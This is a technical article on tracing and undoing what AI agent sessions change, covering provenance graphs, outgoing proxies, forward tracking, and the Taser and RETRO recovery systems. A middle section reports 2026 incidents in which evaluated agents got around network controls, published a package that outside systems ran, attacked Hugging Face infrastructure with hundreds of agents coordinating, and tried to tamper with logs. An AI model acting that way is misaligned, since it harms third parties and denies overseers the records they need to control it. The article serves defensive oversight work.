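One connection can carry requests from many turns, so a connection identifier doesn't separate them. Distributed tracing, which companies use to follow a request through their internal services, attaches an identifier to each request. The caller generates a random trace identifier and sends it in a header. Each service logs the identifier and includes it in any calls it makes to other services. Each step also has its own identifier and records its parent's, so software can later rebuild the calls as a tree.

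If A sent such a header with a cloud request, and the agent's log stored the same identifier with the tool call, the operator could look up the exact change in the provider's log. The service would have to store the identifier, pass it on and let the operator search its logs. A service that ignores the header still carries out the request, so the agent's side gets no warning that the link is missing. Programs the agent starts must also add the header, and a script such as P1 would do so only if its network library were set up for tracing.

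Many services create an identifier for each request and return it with the response. The operator then doesn't need the service to adopt a tracing format, but the agent's software has to save the identifier. Software that keeps only the part of the response it shows to the model may discard the identifier.

### Recording at an outgoing proxy

An operator can record network calls without help from the remote service by routing outgoing traffic through a proxy. The proxy decrypts each request, stores it, encrypts it again and forwards it, then does the same with the response. For event 9, the proxy's log could include the commit's contents, the branch and the server's reply.

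The proxy makes more work for the operator. Programs on the host must trust its certificate, and some will refuse to connect because they accept only the service's own certificate. A push over SSH needs separate handling because SSH is a different encrypted protocol. The log will contain passwords and access keys, so the operator has to protect it.

The proxy also records only the request and the reply. If the Git server replies and then starts a build that updates a public website, the log includes the reply but not the website update. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the only way to find out whether the server accepted the commit is to check the server.

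The proxy's log is complete only if all traffic goes through the proxy. OpenAI described a related arrangement in an August 2026 report on its research environment. Containers used internal copies of public package collections, and some reached the web through a centrally controlled cache. One purpose was to attribute a model's network actions. During tests that summer, agents found ways around these controls.

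### Receipts and version identifiers

The best evidence of a remote change comes from the service that made it. A Git commit's identifier is a hash that covers its contents and history, so the host and the server calculate the same value. A storage service that keeps old versions can return an identifier for each new one. A receipt signed by the service, stating what it changed, when, and in response to which request, would be stronger evidence. The operator could later use it to prove that the service had reported the change, but the service would have to offer such receipts.

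With any of these, the remote change can have its own nodes in PROV:

```
entity(ex:commit1, [prov:type='ex:Commit'])
activity(ex:receive1)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:commit1, ex:receive1, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:receive1, ex:gitserver, -)
wasInformedBy(ex:receive1, ex:push1)
```

Here *ex:push1* is the push on the host, and *ex:receive1* is the server's handling of it. These statements belong in their own bundle, attributed to the service.

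### The records investigators used in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package to a public registry, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it.

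The review found the incidents through transcripts, which record each run at the agent level. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A provenance graph of the machine that published the package would have ended at the upload. Unless the package contacted that machine again, finding the 15 systems would have required records from the registry or from the systems themselves.

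In the other case, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company did not yet know which model was responsible. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later account of about 17,600 actions. The company reconstructed these actions from agent logs retrieved from an outside machine, then matched them with its own platform logs.

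OpenAI was investigating its own alerts separately. On 20 July, a week after the last of those actions, the two companies connected their records through details that appeared in both: stolen credentials, the name of an OpenAI server and an account at a third company. These details linked the investigations as a whole, but tracing each remote effect to a particular agent's action would require an identifier for each request.

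In an independent review of over a thousand unredacted transcripts, Redwood Research and METR (2026), which study the risks of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents ran in separate sandboxes and communicated through a shared internal service, so a recorder in one sandbox could have captured only that agent's connection to the service. OpenAI set the dates for the review, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, which limits what the review could establish about earlier activity.

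*Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, examines the remote side, analysing more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories. According to Greenblatt (2026), some agents also tried to tamper with logs, so investigators need at least some records that the agents can't reach.

### What an operator can recover

The table assumes a whole-system recorder and an agent log on the host. The third column applies only if the other party kept its records and is willing to share them.

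| Remote effect | Visible on the host | Recoverable with cooperation | Unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit pushed to a Git server | Connection, byte counts and files read; usually the commit's identifier | The change on the server and any builds it started | Unlogged downloads and what people did with the code |
| File overwritten in cloud storage | Connection and byte counts; the request itself, with a proxy | The new version and the account that wrote it | The old contents, if nobody kept a version or backup |
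| Cloud database deleted | Connection and byte counts, much like those of a harmless query | The time of the deletion and the account responsible | The data, if there was no backup |
| Action by a remote tool server | Connection; the tool call and its result, in the agent's log | The server's actions and its calls to other services | Effects at services that kept no log |
| Email sent by the mail program (event 12) | The path from report.csv to the connection | Delivery, from the mail server's log | Copies outside the recipients' mail systems, and what readers learned |
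| Package published to a registry | The upload | Downloads, from the registry's log; installations, from each system's owner | Installations from unlogged copies |
| Message to an agent on another machine | Connection to the shared service | The message, from the service or the other agent's transcript | Messages deleted before anyone saved them |
| Model call | Connection; the prompt and response, with probes or a proxy | The provider's copy of the exchange and the exact model version | A definite account of which inputs determined the response |

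## Finding everything a session affected: forward tracking and recovery

To undo a bad session, an operator first needs to know what it affected. Forward tracking through the provenance graph can find the effects on the host, but finding remote effects may require other parties' records.

### The forward-tracking algorithm

The algorithm marks every node that the session could have affected and stores the time when the node got the mark. It first marks A, the AI agent's process, then goes through the events in time order. An event passes the mark from its source to its target only if the source had the mark before the event.

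```
function forward_track(events, root, start):
    marked[root] = start
    for (u, v, t) in events, in time order:
        if u in marked and marked[u] < t and v not in marked:
            marked[v] = t
            cause[v] = (u, t)
    return marked, cause
```

Process-creation edges pass the mark from A to the processes it starts, so the operator only has to name A. The operator can trace any result back to the session using the *cause* table, which stores the event that first marked each node.

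The forward pass takes O(m) time for m events if the log is already in time order, or O(m log m) if the log needs sorting. Memory use grows with the number of marked nodes. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes a similar forward pass, which took 4 to 6 minutes on a day's log of about 13 million operations and about an hour on a week's log. About 80% of that time went into retrieving the events from a database.

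A single pass uses only one time for each event, so it can miss a dependency between overlapping system calls. The software can avoid this by keeping a queue of marked nodes and always taking the one with the earliest mark. For each event that leaves this node and ends after the mark, it marks the target at the event's start or the source's mark time, whichever is later. This takes O(m log m) time at worst. With an index of events by source, the software reads only the events that leave marked nodes.

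### Running it on the worked example

The table shows the single pass applied to the 12 events. A recorder's own timestamps are finer than a minute, so they give the order of the steps within each event.

| Event | Does the source have a mark? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: report.csv → V, 09:00 | No | V stays unmarked |
| 2–3: issue.md → A, W → A | No | No change |
| 4: A → fix.py | Yes | fix.py marked at 10:04 |
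| 5: A → P1 | Yes | P1 marked at 10:05 |
| 6: sales.csv → P1 | No | No change |
| 7: P1 → report.csv | Yes | report.csv marked at 10:06 |
| 8: A → crontab | Yes | crontab marked at 10:08 |
| 9: A → G | Yes | G marked at 10:10 |
| 10: crontab → C, C → P2 | Yes | cron (C) and P2 marked at 02:00 on day 2 |
| 11: P2 → report.csv | Yes | report.csv keeps its earlier mark |
| 12: report.csv → M, M → S | Yes | Mail program (M) and its connection marked at 06:00 |

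The search marks ten nodes and leaves V, issue.md, W and sales.csv unmarked. V read report.csv before the file got its mark, but if V had opened the file again at 11:00, the search would have marked V.

### When cron spreads the mark

The algorithm never removes a mark, so every job that cron starts after 02:00 gets one too. If cron starts a job every ten minutes, the search marks 4,320 jobs over 30 days, and only 30 of them are runs of fix.py. It also marks every file those jobs write, and a nightly backup could carry the mark to another machine.

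Some of these links could be real. A rewrote the whole crontab, and changing its PATH line, which tells cron where to look for programs, could affect every job. An operator therefore needs a way to drop most of the links without assuming all of them are false.

One remedy is to mark a child of cron only if it loads a marked file or if the session added or changed the crontab line that started it. P2 meets both conditions, and the unrelated jobs meet neither. The second condition is needed because a new line could run a program that was already installed and load no marked file. Checking it requires the old and new text of the crontab. The rule would still miss the effect of a new PATH line. Forward searches also can't find a job that no longer runs. If A had accidentally deleted the line for the nightly backup, there would be no backup process to mark.

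Goel and colleagues' system, Taser, divides the work of network servers in a similar way. It removes a server process's mark when the process starts reading from a different connection. In a test with a photo gallery on an Apache server, Taser wrongly selected 11 legitimate changes for reversal a day after the incident, compared with 415 when each process kept its mark until it exited. The method relies on connections from outside, so it would not divide cron's work.

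Stopping rules are simpler but riskier. An operator might exclude certain files, such as login records, from passing on marks. In one of Taser's tests, an attacker created an account by editing the password files. Every later login read those files and was marked, so Goel and colleagues added the files to the exclusion list. Two of the three policies they tested then missed the attacker's return two days later and the two files the attacker downloaded. A time limit, such as the expiry times on AgentLoupe's labels, could fail in the same way.

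PrioTracker, a tool from 2018, follows abnormal events first so that an investigator with limited time reaches the suspicious ones early. This ranking loses nothing if the search runs to the end, but a search that stops early misses events that look ordinary, such as a nightly Python script writing a report. When the goal is to find everything a session affected, ranking is better for deciding what to review first than where to stop.

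Goel and colleagues found that no single policy worked best in every test, so they ran several, from strict to loose, and compared the results. Changes that every policy selected were probably real effects of the intrusion, so a person only had to examine those that only some policies selected.

### Sorting the results

A list of marked nodes includes both files that the agent certainly changed and jobs that merely share a scheduler. The operator can sort the list to see what to restore and what to inspect.

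| Group | What belongs in it | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly written | Anything that A or a process it started created, changed, renamed or deleted | fix.py, report.csv after event 7, the crontab, the data sent to the Git server |
| Derived | Later items with evidence, beyond a path in the graph, that they came from the session's output | The report from day 2, because P2 ran fix.py; the email, if its attachment matches that report |
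| Possibly influenced | Marked items connected only by a path | cron's other jobs and the files they wrote |
| Exposed by reading | Data that the session read but did not change | issue.md, sales.csv |

Forward tracking doesn't return the last group, because the edges for reads point into the session. Software has to run a separate query for everything that A and its child processes read. Exposure matters because text that A reads normally goes to the model provider in the next prompt, and it may also leave through other connections. If the session read a password, the operator has to change it, because restoring files won't undo the exposure.

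The same search can run across several hosts if all of them record activity. King, Mao and colleagues (2005) used forward graphs to find other machines a worm had affected on a local network. For AI agents, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, also count contaminated memory, changed behaviour in later tasks and the hijacking of other agents as consequences. They rate ordinary provenance graphs as only partly able to show these effects. The only graph they rate as fully able is their own, which adds goals, reasoning and memory as nodes, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

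### Deletions and renames

A deleted file usually has no later events, so marking it does not lead the search to anything else. It would also be missing from a list made by checking which marked files are still on disk. The search should therefore report each deletion itself as a result. Programs that later fail because the file is missing are harder to find, because many recorders do not log failed attempts to open a file.

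Taser treats a file's name, its contents and its attributes (such as permissions) as separate objects. Suppose A renames sales.csv to sales_old.csv and writes a new sales.csv. Taser marks both names and the new contents, but not the old contents. Recovery can then restore the old file's original name without changing its contents.

Marks on names can also spread too far. In one test, a user's shell was marked because it looked up the name of a program the attacker had replaced. Taser's strictest tested policy then selected two of the user's own new files for removal.

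Taser removes the mark on a file's contents when someone deletes the file or overwrites it completely. If an unmarked program rebuilds report.csv from scratch, the new version is unmarked.

### Taser: restoring files and keeping later work

A provenance graph can show that P1 overwrote report.csv at 10:06, but it does not store the earlier contents of files. Recovering last week's figures requires a snapshot, a backup or a log that includes the data in each write.

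Taser uses a snapshot of the filesystem and a log of this kind. After the forward pass, it restores files in three steps:

1. It leaves every unmarked file as it is.
2. For each file with marked contents, it takes the version in the snapshot and replays the legitimate writes up to the first marked write.
3. For each marked name or attribute, it goes back to the last legitimate value.

In the worked example, Taser would restore last week's report.csv and the old crontab from the previous midnight's snapshot, and remove fix.py. But suppose a colleague added a job to the crontab at noon, two hours after the session. If the search ignores the colleague's read of the marked file, Taser treats the colleague's edit as legitimate but still stops replaying at A's write. It reports a conflict, and a person has to add the colleague's line again.

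Taser resolves some other conflicts automatically. When a legitimate file is in a directory that the attacker created, Taser keeps the directory but adds *.nonexistent* to its name. In another test, an attacker deleted a developer's source file and the developer replaced it with a backup copy. Taser restored the original beside the backup with a version number.

The table shows the results of recovery one day after each incident. Full rollback means restoring a perfect snapshot from just before the attack.

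| Scenario (Taser, 2005) | Correct recovery actions | Legitimate changes lost by full rollback | Strictest policy tested: wrongly reverted / missed | Loosest policy: wrongly reverted / missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal file storage | 507 | 633 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Deleted source files | 739 | 1,877 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Altered grades | 167 | 1,106 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Compromised database | 3 | 814 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
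| Software in the wrong directory | 350 | 1,542 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Weak password on a photo site | 39 | 1,366 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

After a week, full rollback would have lost between 2,557 and 5,338 legitimate changes. Taser's error counts are much lower, but Goel and colleagues chose its exclusion lists by experimenting on the test system, so an operator without that tuning should expect more errors. In the database test, the policies that found the damage restored the tables to their state before the attacker changed them, but could not recover later legitimate updates.

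### RETRO: running the affected steps again

Kim, Wang and colleagues present RETRO in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*. RETRO tries to rebuild the state the machine would have had without the attack. The operator names the unwanted action, and RETRO replaces it with a harmless one, such as an empty write. It then rolls back the affected objects and goes through the later actions that used them. If an action's inputs are unchanged and nothing it wrote needs rebuilding, RETRO skips it. Otherwise, RETRO runs the action again with the repaired inputs.

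This comparison removes many false dependencies. After an attacker edits the password file, every later login depends on that file in the graph. RETRO reruns only the function that looks up the user's entry. If the function returns the same entry, RETRO does not redo the rest of the login. In one recorded attack, RETRO repaired 1 process, 2 function calls and 4 files. Without the comparison, it would have had to repair 430 processes, 20 function calls and 274 files.

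This method could also solve the cron problem. In another test, an attacker had added a line to a script that many users ran. Kim and colleagues found that the repaired script started the same legitimate programs with the same arguments, so RETRO left those programs alone. It cancelled the attacker's program and undid its changes. For cron, the same method should cancel the nightly run of fix.py and keep the other jobs, although none of the ten test scenarios included a scheduler.

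RETRO repaired all ten scenarios, including the six from Taser's tests. Six needed no input from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to repeat work by hand. Logging added high overhead in these 2010 tests. Compiling the Linux kernel took 557 seconds instead of 295 on one core, or 351 seconds when a second core could do the logging. Continuous compiling would produce 100 to 150 GB of logs a day. Repair time grew much more slowly than the log because RETRO indexes it. Undoing one small attack took 0.3 seconds when the log contained only the attack, and 4.7 seconds when it also contained a kernel build 10,000 times larger.

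An AI agent would expose RETRO's main weakness, its dependence on outside systems. If the operator cancels the whole session, A never runs and nobody has to call the model again. But if the operator removes only the malicious web page and keeps the rest of the session, A's next prompt would differ. The recorded response would no longer apply, and a new call might produce a different script, so RETRO would have to stop and ask the operator what to do. A later session that had read the first session's files would cause the same problem.

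### Which changes an operator can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' tool calls into five reversibility classes, R0 to R4, before the calls run. Read-only calls generally belong in R0. R1 requires exact restoration, while R2 allows a small remaining difference that the user accepts. Calls that destroy data within a closed system go in R3 by default. R4 covers intended disclosure to outsiders and any call that the classifier doesn't recognise.

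For exact restoration, they require that:

- someone recorded the earlier state in full;
- the person or agent who acted can write it back without anyone else's help;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

With a snapshot, report.csv could meet all three conditions after event 7. Once the mail program sends the new report to an outside recipient, the third condition fails, even though the operator can still restore the file. If a class assumes a saved copy, the software must confirm the copy before the call, and the audit record must include a reference to it. A recorder could attach that reference to the file's version in the provenance graph, which would link each change to the contents it replaced.

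Waghmare and Sufi's list rates 536 tools, with higher ratings for actions that are harder to undo. It puts 333 tools in R0, and 115 of the other 203 in R4. These ratings are drafts, and they may understate how many actions are hard to undo. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

They also tested what happens when someone edits a file after the agent. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later work every time. A three-way merge compares the version before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current one, and removes only the agent's change. It preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a database test, dropping a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone else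 had added. These were small, artificial cases in which no two writers acted at once, but they show that returning to the earlier state can conflict with keeping legitimate work.

### Bad state that later sessions copy

Restoring the original file may not be enough if its contents have spread to other files. Suppose A wrote a false rule about unpaid orders into its memory file. A second session loaded the file, summarised it in a project guide and wrote two scripts that follow the rule. Deleting the rule from the memory file leaves the guide and the scripts in place, and a third session could read the guide and write the rule back into memory.

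Researchers have little evidence on how well AI agents' operators can repair such chains. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found that work on repairing the descendants of bad state "remains sparse". They argue that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, while recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could become active again. A test that only checks whether the software blocked the harmful action doesn't show whether the cause remains. *Always-On Agents* similarly treats a stored item as recoverable only if operators can also roll back the state and decisions that came from it, and calls rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's stored state.

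Forward tracking can list the possible descendants if the recorder covered every session that read the memory file. The operator then has to repair them in an order that prevents the bad state from returning. In the worked example, the operator stops any running copy of A, restores the crontab and removes fix.py, and only then restores report.csv, so that cron can't overwrite the report again. Memory files and project guides also have to be clean before the next session starts.

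## Why whole-system provenance saw little production use

An operator can list an AI agent's changes only if a provenance recorder was running during the session, and most machines don't run one. Researchers have had working recorders since 2003. In 2017, CamFlow's developers wrote that organisations had not adopted them because the recorders slowed machines too much, ran on outdated kernels and were hard to move to newer ones, produced too much data, and covered only a single machine.

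Later work eased all four problems. eAudit runs on unmodified kernels with less overhead, full dependence preservation shrinks logs about sevenfold, and TRACE joins records from several hosts. Adoption remained rare, so these technical limits only partly explain it.

### What security teams wanted

Many organisations use endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which install a sensor on each machine, send its events to a central server and raise alarms about suspicious activity. For *Are we there yet?* (2023), Dong, Li and colleagues asked people who build and use these products about provenance graphs. They interviewed ten technical managers, five at organisations that used EDR products and five at EDR vendors, then surveyed security engineers, keeping 37 of 48 questionnaires after removing outliers. They also measured existing tools.

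All ten managers considered provenance graphs more effective than conventional EDR, mainly because a graph connects an alarm to its causes. Two said a novice could learn to read most graphs in one or two weeks. Two of the user organisations and two of the vendors had already adopted the technique. The interviewees had volunteered and knew the research well, so they may have been more enthusiastic than the rest of the industry.

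Cost stopped the others. According to Dong and colleagues, managers try to minimise

total cost = expected loss from attacks + operating cost.

Buyers cannot observe the expected loss from attacks. Once a product passes a detection test, they treat that loss as a constant and compare products by operating cost. Eight of ten respondents ranked the burden on monitored machines as the most important factor, and only two listed accuracy at all. One vendor had tried provenance-based detection for a customer with 1,200 hosts. Each host's graph needed about 800 MB of server memory, and the server ran out of memory after 40 hosts.

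Questionnaire respondents most often said a recorder should slow programs by less than 3%. In the tests, Linux Audit slowed the Nginx web server by as much as 821% on a single-core virtual machine. LTTng, the lightest of the three recorders, slowed Nginx, Redis and PostMark by 7% to 15% on average, but it slowed a Python web framework and two processor-heavy programs by less than 2%.

The table compares the engineers' other limits with the results of three detectors on data from more than 300 machines at ten customers. HOLMES uses hand-written rules, while ProvDetector and UNICORN learn what normal activity looks like.

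| Requirement (2023) | Limit | HOLMES | ProvDetector | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server memory per host | Under 20 MB | 84 MB | 240 MB | 219 MB |
| Nodes in an alarm's graph | Under 50 | 81 | 5 | 17,853 |
| Alarms per host per day | Under 0.1 | 12.1 | 56.3 | 0.13 |

No detector met more than one limit. But server memory use and alarm counts come mostly from watching every machine continuously for unknown attacks. An operator who searches after a session, starting from a known process, has no alarms to sort and can leave the graph on disk until the search. The slowdown remains, because the recorder has to run either way.

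### Detection failed where capture had worked

Much of the research has gone into detectors that learn normal behaviour from provenance graphs and flag departures from it. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight of these systems in one framework and judged them "not viable for practical deployment", despite their near-perfect published results. A simple neural network achieved the best known detection results on five of seven datasets.

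Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, list nine shortcomings in these systems. Some systems had trained on their test data, and results varied widely between runs with identical settings. Many alerts contained tens of thousands of nodes or events, though the researchers found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes in each attack dataset when they checked by hand. They also question the datasets because the artificial background activity makes attacks easier to find.

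Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five detectors on data from two commercial security services with about 15,000 users. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious node above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On a Windows test machine, the average AUC was 0.87 when the detectors had trained on that machine's data. It fell to 0.60 when they had trained on another user's machine, and to 0.49 when they had trained on a Linux machine.

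Performance dropped across platforms in only one direction. On the Linux test machine, the average AUC was 0.51 with training data from the same machine and 0.64 with more varied data from Windows. Average AUCs on two real attacks were also poor, at 0.61 and 0.57, although one detector, NodLink, scored above 0.9 on both.

On a machine whose activity changed daily, three of the five detectors wrongly flagged more than 23% of what they examined. They would probably have the same problem on a machine running an AI coding agent, because each session brings new scripts, file names and commands.

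These tests measured how well software could find an attack in a record, not whether the record contained the attack. In one of the real attacks, intruders installed hidden cryptocurrency-mining software. The recorded graph contained 31,729 nodes that Xiao and colleagues labelled malicious, yet four of the five detectors ranked them little better than chance, or worse. An operator who knows which process was the AI agent can start a forward search there without the ranking.

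Capture can lose events and miss some system calls, as described earlier. Xiao and colleagues also found that the choice of node identifiers changed the graph substantially. One dataset's graph had 4,463 nodes when they identified network connections by remote address alone, and 24,623 when they included the port. This choice also affects an operator's search, for example when it involves uploads to and downloads from a shared server.

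Grouping repeated runs of the same program could also shorten an operator's list. In the mining attack, NodLink correctly flagged 27,329 nodes that came from only 112 distinct entities, because the same programs had run many times. In the worked example, 30 nightly runs of fix.py could similarly appear as one entry with 30 dates.

### What organisations record instead

*How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam et al., 2026) reports that organisations usually keep the events from their EDR sensors instead of full system-call logs. These events take up less space because vendors designed them for rules that check whether an access happened, not how often or in what order. Carbon Black, for example, logs that a process opened a file, but not each read and write or when the process closed it. CrowdStrike has 58 event types for writing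 particular kinds of file but apparently none for reading a file.

Liu and colleagues rebuilt provenance graphs from Carbon Black's events. They first labeled each edge with only its start time. Forward searches usually worked, but backward searches failed to find true causes. An access at time t could start a flow that continues for as long as the process runs, so they instead gave each edge the interval [t, ∞), which becomes [t, u] if the process ends at time u.

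This method can add a false result to the worked example. The spreadsheet program V opened report.csv at 09:00, before the session. If V was still running when P1 overwrote the file at 10:06, its edge from report.csv would still be open, and forward tracking from A would mark V. The whole-system graph excluded V because V's only recorded read came before the write.

Liu and colleagues say the rebuilt graph should contain every flow that a whole-system graph would, but they checked it against a known attack, not a second recorder. If a product doesn't record reads, the graph would be incomplete. It would lack the edge from sales.csv to P1 and the mail program's read of report.csv, so a forward search would not find the email.

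In the test, four graduate students used Windows workstations for three weeks in 2024 while a colleague simulated an attack. The attack graph had 33 nodes on a Linux file server and 3,173 on a Windows server. Windows runs many operating-system services as ordinary processes, and one of them was connected to more than 1,900 others. Liu and colleagues reduced the Windows graphs by 91% to 98% with four rules:

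- Ignore 80 services whose conversations with different programs are independent.
- For some other services, follow only events within two seconds of each other.
- Merge files and settings with similar paths.
- Remove files and settings that only one process used.

All the attack steps remained connected, but the last rule would be a mistake for an operator checking an AI agent's work. If A creates a file that no other process has opened yet, the rule removes one of the session's direct changes from the graph. Merging similar paths would also hide which files the operator needs to restore. Applying the two-second rule to the link through cron would break it, because the job runs 16 hours after the edit.

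Linux operators also use event monitors such as Falco, which can collect system calls through eBPF and checks them against a set of rules. A monitor that keeps only the events that match would not retain an ordinary write to report.csv. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine Falco's rules with NodLink in *SYSARMOR*, which receives a continuous stream of Linux Audit events. They tested it for one week on one machine at a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, where a team simulated an attack.

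The rules produced 38,588 alerts, 7,525 of them for changes to the crontab. An analyst could easily miss the AI agent's edit in event 8 in a list that long. NodLink and a companion tool instead produced one graph of the attack, with 201 nodes and 1,982 edges. Analysts at the institute reported more false alarms whenever the machine's main work changed and said they needed more help repairing damage after an alert.

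SysArmor's slowest step was converting raw audit records into a standard format, not running the detection model. In a replay, the full system processed about 9,000 events a second, and Li and colleagues estimate from this that one server could handle more than 150 machines. They did not optimise the conversion code, so it may be possible to make it faster, but they have not tested the system with that many live machines.

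SysArmor was built for detection, and its retention periods can also be too short for an operator who wants to trace a change. It keeps raw records for 3 days, converted events for 7 and alerts for 30. An operator who discovered a bad edit two weeks after the session might find an alert about it but would no longer have the events needed to build a graph.

### Whether AI agents change the balance

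The strongest reason to reconsider whole-system provenance for AI agents is that the operator knows where to start tracing. This removes the need for a detector, along with its training data, false alarms and much of its server memory. Forward tracking can still return too many results, but that is a smaller problem than searching thousands of machines for an unknown attack.

Waiting for the model also hides some of the overhead. If a recorder slows local work by a fraction o, and a session spends a share w of its time waiting for the model, the whole session slows by about

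(1 − w) × o.

eAudit slowed seven benchmarks by an average of 18%. At that rate, a session would stay within the engineers' 3% limit if it spent at least five-sixths of its time waiting, but one that mostly compiled software would exceed it. Other programs on a shared host would also slow down, with no model latency to mask the slowdown.

An operator who runs agents in cloud sandboxes can choose the kernel and put the recorder in a base image that every session uses. This largely avoids having to install a research recorder on many different machines, but it doesn't help with agents on developers' own computers. Most recorders in the research literature run on Linux, while Liu and colleagues cite figures from May 2025 in which Windows ran on 70% of workstations and Linux on 4%. Developers could run the agent in a Linux virtual machine, but the recorder would capture only what happens inside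 it.

Language models could reduce the labour of reading provenance graphs. *MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a backward search among several model-based agents. One proposes what to look for next, and another turns the proposal into a database query, counting the matches before retrieving them so that a busy node doesn't return too many results. For each event, one agent generates an argument that it was malicious, another generates an argument that it was harmless, and a third decides between them. This counters a single model's tendency to agree with the suspicion in its instructions.

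On 14 attack scenarios, Minos had an average recall of 0.92 and precision of 0.64. At those rates, if 100 events belonged to an attack, Minos would find 92 of them along with about 52 unrelated events. An analyst reconstructing an attack can work with that, but an operator cleaning up after an AI agent could miss a changed crontab if it were among the eight events Minos didn't find. SherAgent has a similar limitation. Both tools suit questions such as "where did this file come from?", while an ordinary forward search should produce the list of what the agent changed. The graph can also contain commands and file names that an attacker or the agent wrote, which could mislead a model that reads them.

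There is also no standard way to test whether a complete system works. *From Agent Traces to Trust* reviewed 71 works, including 26 benchmarks or datasets, and found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. The review may have missed one, since it collected works by following citations from 15 chosen works. Without such a benchmark, an operator can't compare two products advertised as finding everything an agent changed. The detection datasets are a poor substitute because they label the nodes in an attack, not every effect of a chosen process.

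Provenance recorders need continuing maintenance because the kernel changes regularly. A link to the agent's prompts can also break when the agent's software changes, as with AgentSight's byte patterns for Claude Code. For their measurements, Dong and colleagues chose three actively maintained industrial recorders and excluded most of the others, including CamFlow and PASS, as outdated and without downstream users. Before relying on SPADE or CamFlow, which both began as research projects, an operator should check that the latest release supports the host's kernel and decide who will update it when the kernel changes.

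It is also unclear who would pay for this. An AI agent that overwrites a report by mistake may never trigger a security alarm, so a security team has little reason to keep a detailed record. The engineers who need that record may not control which sensor runs on the host or how long its data lasts. Dong and colleagues interviewed security managers, who chose products for detecting attacks, so their study does not estimate what teams running AI agents would pay to trace and undo ordinary mistakes.
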